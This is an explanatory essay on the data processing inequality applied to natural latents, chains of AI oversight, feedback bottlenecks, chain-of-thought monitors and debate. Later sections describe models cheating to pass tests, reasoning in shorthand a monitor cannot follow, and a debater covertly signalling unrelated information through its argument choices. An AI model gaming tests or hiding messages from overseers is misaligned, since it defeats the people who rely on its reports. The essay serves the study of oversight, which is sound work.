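It does not answer Soares. Suppose the system is 1,000 tosses of a coin with unknown bias. The other 999 tosses give a good estimate of the bias, so each redrawn toss lands heads with roughly the right probability. But the proportion of heads drifts a little with every redraw, and after hundreds of thousands of redraws it has little connection with the original. In the infinite limit the redundant information is zero, even though the bias is a very natural abstraction.

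The definition also depends on how one divides the system into variables. If every variable has one exact duplicate, all the information in the system counts as redundant, so Wentworth would resample several variables at once. Jenner and colleagues give a harder case, in which two particles are always on the same side of a line, so knowing which side one is on also tells you where the other is. Describing the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles instead can remove the redundancy. Wentworth answers that physical influence is local, which favours variables that describe small patches of space. Jenner was not convinced, since physicists routinely use centres of mass.

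A related proposal is the minimal latent. A latent is a variable in someone's model that they do not observe directly, such as the bias of a coin. A minimal latent is the smallest one that explains all the dependence between the parts of a system, so that the parts are independent for anyone who knows its value. This definition favors small summaries, but the smallest latent that explains all the dependence may still be large.

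Wentworth's Lightcone Theorem (2023) was a first exact result for finite systems. It applies to a network in which each variable directly affects only its neighbours, after T steps of resampling. Influence spreads by at most one link per step, so no random draw can have affected two regions that are at least 2T links apart. Given the starting state, the final states of those regions are therefore exactly independent.

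Commenters found this almost obvious, and Wentworth agreed that it was, once seen. But the starting state is as large as the whole system, so to get a summary, Wentworth keeps only the part that is relevant to the final state. The inequality still matters here because that relevant information can only shrink as T grows. A larger T gives a coarser summary that explains only the dependence between regions further apart. How to approximate such a summary, or write it down efficiently, remained open.

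### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, do without resampling and without infinite limits. They take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and define a natural latent as a variable that meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent for anyone who knows the latent.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the latent.

For two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium, the temperature nearly meets both conditions. Either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature precisely, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk give almost no further information about those in the other.

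Their central theorem is that any variable Λ that satisfies mediation determines any variable R that satisfies redundancy. They prove it with diagrams, but for two parts, X₁ and X₂, it follows from the data processing inequality. Given Λ, X₁ and X₂ share no information, so nothing computed from X₁ can share information with anything computed from X₂. Since R can be computed from either part, R shares no information with itself given Λ, which is possible only if Λ determines R.

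The approximate version follows from the chain rule. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ still share up to ε₁ bits given Λ, and that either part leaves up to ε₂ bits of uncertainty about R. Then

H(R|Λ) = I(R;X₁|Λ) + H(R|Λ,X₁)

The last term is at most ε₂. The term before it is at most I(X₂;X₁|Λ) + I(R;X₁|Λ,X₂), which is at most ε₁ + ε₂. Altogether,

H(R|Λ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

Wentworth and Lorell give this error bound. In their worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and records whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that result. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most 0.12 bits.

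Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that explains the dependence between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it, whatever else Bob's model contains. Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially explains the dependence. His latent determines Alice's in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it alone, which is the redundancy condition.

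This answers Soares, because the errors are in bits and the system can be arbitrarily small. Retransmission is no longer a problem either, since the theorem involves no sequence of layers that could lose a message and recover it. The theorem only partly addresses the size of the summary. A natural latent contains only information that every explanation of the dependence must include, but if X₁ and X₂ are identical copies of a long book, it is the entire book.

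Many systems have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the two parts are independent given some quantity that each part determines exactly. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are copies of a fair bit, each flipped independently with probability 0.1. The original bit explains all the dependence between them, but either copy leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem's bound is 0.94 bits out of a maximum of 1, so it guarantees almost nothing. With hundreds of copies on each side, a majority vote on either side would recover the original bit with negligible error. Wentworth and Lorell recommend such grouping in general, for example treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

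The theorem also assumes that the agents' predictions agree exactly, and *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) examines what happens when they agree only approximately. Suppose Alice thinks that two random strings of a million bits are independent. Bob agrees, except that he gives a probability of one in 1,000 to their being identical. Their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. Alice needs no latent. Bob's latent records whether the strings are identical and, if so, what they contain. It explains all the dependence he expects, and either string leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about it, so it is very nearly natural. Yet it has about 1,000 bits of entropy, and nothing in Alice's model corresponds to it. Real agents never agree exactly, so a guarantee for humans and AI systems would have to exclude cases like this one.

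Finally, Bob's latent can determine Alice's even if no one can do the translation. Jenner and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 with the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to perform and practically impossible to undo. A concept scrambled this way keeps all its information, as a message does under RSA encryption, but a researcher who found it inside an AI system would not recognise it. Wentworth lists the representation of natural latents among the main open problems, along with the laws that relate them to one another. By the end of 2025, he had shifted most of the work towards finding the next place to make progress.

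## What does the inequality imply about chains of oversight?

An oversight chain is a sequence of people or AI systems in which each relies on the previous one's report to make its judgement. For example, one AI system writes a program, a second reviews it, a third summarises the review, and a person reads the summary. If each sees only the previous report, the facts and the reports form a Markov chain. By the data processing inequality, the person cannot learn more about the facts than the least informative link passes on.

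Suppose the program has one fault, which is equally likely to be in any of 16 modules. Identifying the module takes four bits. If the summary can only be green, amber or red, the person receives at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, however good the review was. A fourth AI that checks the summary cannot raise this limit unless it looks at the program or the review.

How much the limit matters depends on the decision. Repairing the program requires all four bits, but deciding whether to release it requires only one, which three colours can convey.

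Several recent papers make this argument about AI systems. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies it to AI agents that pass each other messages. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent would see, and M the messages that a team would compute from C. Then I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M). A single agent with C could always write the messages itself and continue as the team would, so an ideal single agent never does worse. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain inside one product, from a model's internal computation to its written reasoning, then to the provider's summary of that reasoning, and then to the explanation a user sees. A summary may drop the hesitations and self-corrections that an overseer would need to judge how confident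 the model was.

If an organisation trains an AI only on its own writing, the inequality implies that the training cannot supply facts that the writing does not reflect. This partly supports the informal version of the argument, "garbage in, garbage out", which suggests that such an AI could never report that the organisation's views are groundless. But the AI could still find contradictions in the writing, because that takes computation and no new facts.

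Letting the last overseer read everything works only if the overseer can use it all. Tran and Kiela assume "perfect context utilization". *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that in their own experiments, the team beats the single agent once the single agent's context is badly corrupted. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) finds that teams do better when the benefit of shorter contexts outweighs the information lost in messages, and that stronger models benefit less. According to *PACE* (2026), teams can also avoid the bound when their members hold different documents, use outside tools or run code. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) reports that AI agents can struggle to use even messages that leave nothing out.

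In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) model chains of AI overseers in terms of relative skill, not bits of information. Each overseer's chance of success depends on its skill relative to the stronger system it oversees. Every step has to succeed, so the whole chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. For a final system 400 points above the first overseer on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, they estimate a success rate of 51.7% in a debate game and between 9% and 14% in three other games.

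### From values to feedback

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, applies the inequality to training an AI on human feedback. What people truly want, U, shapes their judgments H, which they express as feedback Y, such as a rating. Given the public context S, such as the question the AI had to answer, these form a Markov chain U → H → Y. People lose information when they form a judgment and again when they express it. If C is the most that the tighter of these two stages can carry, averaged over contexts, then

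I(U;Y|S) ≤ C

Cao turns this into a minimum error rate with Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates remaining uncertainty to wrong guesses. Suppose there are M equally likely targets and the AI has to identify the right one. It starts with log₂ M bits of uncertainty, and feedback removes at most C. The remaining uncertainty has two parts. Whether the AI's guess is right accounts for at most one bit. If the guess is wrong, which happens with probability P, the identity of the right target accounts for at most log₂ M more. Therefore

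log₂ M − C ≤ 1 + P log₂ M

P ≥ 1 − (C + 1)/log₂ M

With 1,024 targets and four bits of feedback, P is at least 1 − 5/10, or one half. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is also at least one half. Eight bits would lower the minimum to 10%. With about a million targets and four bits, the minimum would be 75%.

The actual error can be much higher than this minimum. If a person names the right target half the time and a random wrong one otherwise, they convey almost exactly four bits, and an AI that copies their answer is wrong half the time. If the person instead presses one of 16 buttons, they also convey at most four bits, but the AI can then give at most 16 different answers, so it is wrong for at least 98% of targets.

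The minimum loss falls sharply when near misses are penalized only slightly. Suppose the AI has to put ten items in a person's order of preference, and the loss is the fraction of the 45 pairs that it orders wrongly. There are about 3.6 million possible orders, but two of them may differ in only one pair. With four bits of feedback, the minimum loss that Cao's construction guarantees is only about 1.7%.

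### Do more labels help?

Cao concludes that with the targets and the capacity fixed, "more samples alone cannot lower the risk". This holds in the theorem's setting, where the AI receives one signal about each target and every target is new. For example, if each stranger in a line chooses a number from 1 to 1,024 and gives the AI a four-bit hint about it, the AI gets only four bits about the next stranger's number, however many strangers it has already met.

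Repeated signals about the same target give more information than one signal. As with the bit sent in three copies, the majority of three independent yes-or-no reports, each wrong 10% of the time, is wrong 2.8% of the time. With 1,024 possible targets, if ten people each name the right one half the time and a random wrong one otherwise, the most frequently named target is right about 99% of the time. Cao's mathematics is consistent with this, since the paper's limit on what a trained model can learn about all its targets together grows in proportion to the number of labels.

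Human feedback probably lies somewhere between these two cases. A person's values do not change completely from one question to the next, so a label on one answer is also evidence of how that person would judge another. The model's training data before feedback may also have contained a great deal about human values, and the bound on feedback does not cover this side information.

However, repetition removes only independent errors. If people know what they think but sometimes press the wrong button, the errors arise between H and Y, and more reports will reveal H almost perfectly. If everyone shares a single mistaken judgment, the error arises between U and H. A thousand reports will then reveal the mistaken H very precisely but give no information about U beyond what H contains.

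Rodriguez Dominguez (2026) proves in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* that if two different truths lead people to give exactly the same labels, no number of labels can distinguish them. The paper's main theorem is that a system trained only on human signals keeps a minimum error even with unlimited data. But the theorem assumes that the system which best fits the human labels falls short of the best possible one, so it shows that more data can't close such a gap but doesn't show that there is one.

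The paper's test on real preference data does little to establish the gap, because the models did worse than random guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. Small models trained on 1,000 human comparisons correctly predicted which of two answers people preferred 40–44% of the time, and 44–47% with the best mix of human labels and scores from another language model.

### Reading a model's reasoning

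Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ask how much this can help a monitor, a second AI that checks the first for some property. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y the property, for example whether a program passes its tests by cheating. They compare an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning with an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. The gain in accuracy satisfies

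0 ≤ gain ≤ √(2 I(Y;Z|X))

with information in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). If the reasoning adds 0.001 bits about the property, accuracy can rise by at most 3.7 percentage points, and 0.01 bits allow at most 12 points. For a yes-or-no property the bound says nothing above about 0.18 bits. It then exceeds 50 points, and no monitor can gain more than that, because always giving the likelier answer is already right at least half the time.

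The property Y depends only on the output O and the prompt X, so Z → O → Y is a Markov chain given X, where Z is the model's reasoning. The data processing inequality then gives I(Y;Z|X) ≤ I(O;Z|X). If the reasoning shares no information with the output given the prompt, it cannot help a monitor that already sees the prompt predict the property.

Reasoning can be connected to the output without helping an overseer detect cheating. For example, it might reveal which programming library the model will use but nothing about whether it will cheat. Even reasoning that carries information about cheating may not improve the accuracy of the overseer's guesses. Suppose one program in 100 cheats, the reasoning looks suspicious for one program in 30, and 30% of the suspicious programs cheat. The reasoning then carries 0.05 bits of information about cheating. But "not cheating" is the better guess even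 for suspicious programs, so the best possible accuracy is 99% with or without the reasoning. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because an overseer who inspected only the suspicious programs would catch every cheat.

Real monitors fall short of the ideal one, and Anwar and colleagues divide the shortfall into two errors:

- Information gap: the monitor reads the reasoning but mispredicts what the model will do.
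- Elicitation error: the monitor would misjudge the property even if it knew the output.

A monitor has an information gap if it cannot follow a model's private shorthand, and an elicitation error if it correctly predicts the program the model will write but does not recognise it as cheating. Together, these errors reduce the monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error)). Despite the name "information gap", both are failures to use information that the reasoning contains. A model that monitors its own reasoning has no information gap, because it can predict its own output exactly as well as the reasoning allows, but it may still misjudge whether that output is cheating.

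Li, Ma and colleagues asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade other models' analyses of security flaws as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On 59 analyses by DeepSeek-14B, the jury agreed with the human grade 42% of the time, whereas always answering "correct" would have agreed 53% of the time. Across analyses by three models, the jury marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. A human expert who saw the same material agreed with the original human grades much more closely than the jury did. The sample is small, but it suggests that the jury did not use some of the information in the material.

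### Does the inequality explain why self-review stalls?

The inequality seems to limit how far an AI can improve its own work. Li and Shi (2026), in *Interaction Scaling*, argue that a model rereading its own answer "cannot learn anything it did not already know". In their notation, the correct answer A*, the model's weights and prompt (Θ, X), its answer A and its critique R form a Markov chain, so

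I(A*;R) ≤ I(A*;(Θ,X))

One experiment tested four ways of using extra computation on 15 hard coding tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4 and a limit of 20,000 tokens (pieces of text) per task. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes many programs and one is kept. The experiment used the true tests to choose that program, so the method succeeded whenever any of the programs passed.

| Method | Use of the test results | Tasks passed |
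|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | None | 73.3% |
| Best-of-N sampling | To choose among finished programs | 86.7% |
| One agent revising its work | To guide the next version | 97.8% |
| Proposer and reviewer | To guide the next version | 100% |

Best-of-N sampling stopped at 86.7% because on two of the 15 tasks the model never wrote a program that passed. The inequality does not explain this limit, since the chosen program depends on test results from outside the model and the process is therefore not the closed chain that the argument needs. Li and Shi recognise this and explain sampling separately. The tests also provide far less information when used for selection than when used for feedback. Choosing one of eight programs conveys at most three bits, while a failure report can include the input that broke the program and the output it should have produced.

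It is also unclear whether the inequality explains the result for longer reasoning. If the task description fully specifies what the program should do, the prompt already contains all the information needed to determine which programs are correct. The model's difficulty is then computational, like that of a code-breaker who has the ciphertext but too little time to decrypt it. When Li and Shi divided the tokens differently in another run, the model passed 86.7% of the tasks with longer reasoning alone.

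A smaller comparison is also evidence against a strict ceiling. When the model reviewed its code without seeing test results, the number of tasks passed rose from 10 to 13. With test results, it rose by the same amount, from 11 to 14, using about 40% as many tokens. These are single runs, and the system keeps its best-scoring version, so the tests may have contributed to the first gain too. Still, the inequality allows large gains from self-review, because it limits information about the correct answer, not the quality of the next attempt. Li and Shi make this point in an appendix and treat their measurements as the real evidence.

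Those measurements do show that test results are useful feedback. But the perfect score should be read with some caution, because it came from the same tests whose failures had guided the revisions.

The inequality fits another of their results better. An AI judge rated 14 of 15 figures perfect from screenshots, but a tool that measured the position of every element found layout defects in all but three. Some content ran off the edge of the canvas, and the screenshot cropped it out. No judge, however capable, could have found those defects from the image alone. Other defects, such as one title printed over another, were visible, but the judge's checklist covered the figures' content, not their layout. The difference between 14 and 3 therefore reflects both information missing from the screenshots and information the judge did not use or look for.

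### Ways around the limit

Letting the overseer observe the facts is the most direct way to loosen the bound. How much this side information adds depends on what the overseer can detect with it. Li and Shi gave the self-reviewing model the output of a linter, a program that checks code without running it. The model passed 13 tasks both with and without the linter, because the bugs appeared only when the code ran. On slides, feedback from the measuring tool cut layout defects by 73%, while feedback from the screenshot judge increased them.

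The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says overseers can observe a model's internal activations, its written reasoning, its actions and its messages to other AI systems. It expects the foundations of current oversight to erode, and says that newer methods are not yet mature enough to replace them.

Independent reports also help, because together they can preserve information that a single chain of copies loses. Each report must trace back to the facts without passing through a shared source. Three reviewers who read the same summary can correct each other's mistakes, but together they still know no more about the program than the summary conveys. Reviewers who each examine the program avoid this limit, although they may still share blind spots if they are copies of one model.

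A checkable proof can help an overseer even when it adds no information in Shannon's sense. For example, an overseer who could never find the two prime factors of a 600-digit number can quickly multiply two proposed factors and see whether the product matches. The number already determines its factors, but the overseer can't use that information until the proof supplies them.

Debate extends this idea to questions without a short proof. Two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras write that the debaters understand the full tree of relevant information, while the human "verifies just one path down the tree". If every claim rests on two others, the tree has about a million claims 20 levels down, but a single path to that level has only 20 steps.

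*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version of debate with cross-examination. One debater goes through a long computation and states a probability for the result of each step. The other can stop the debate at any step and dispute it, and the judge checks only that step. The number of checks doesn't grow with the length of the computation, but if the disputed step is a human judgment, the protocol as stated calls for tens of millions of repeated judgments, even when errors in single steps have only a moderate effect on the final answer.

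The judge also needs some way to check the disputed step. If the debaters disagree about what an engineer saw and there is no other evidence, the judge gets two more reports but cannot test either of them.

A debate can lead the judge to the correct verdict and still convey other information. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can choose among winning arguments to convey information about an unrelated matter, and that the total amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, a debater truthfully defending a company's sales forecast could pick supporting facts that also reveal a planned merger.
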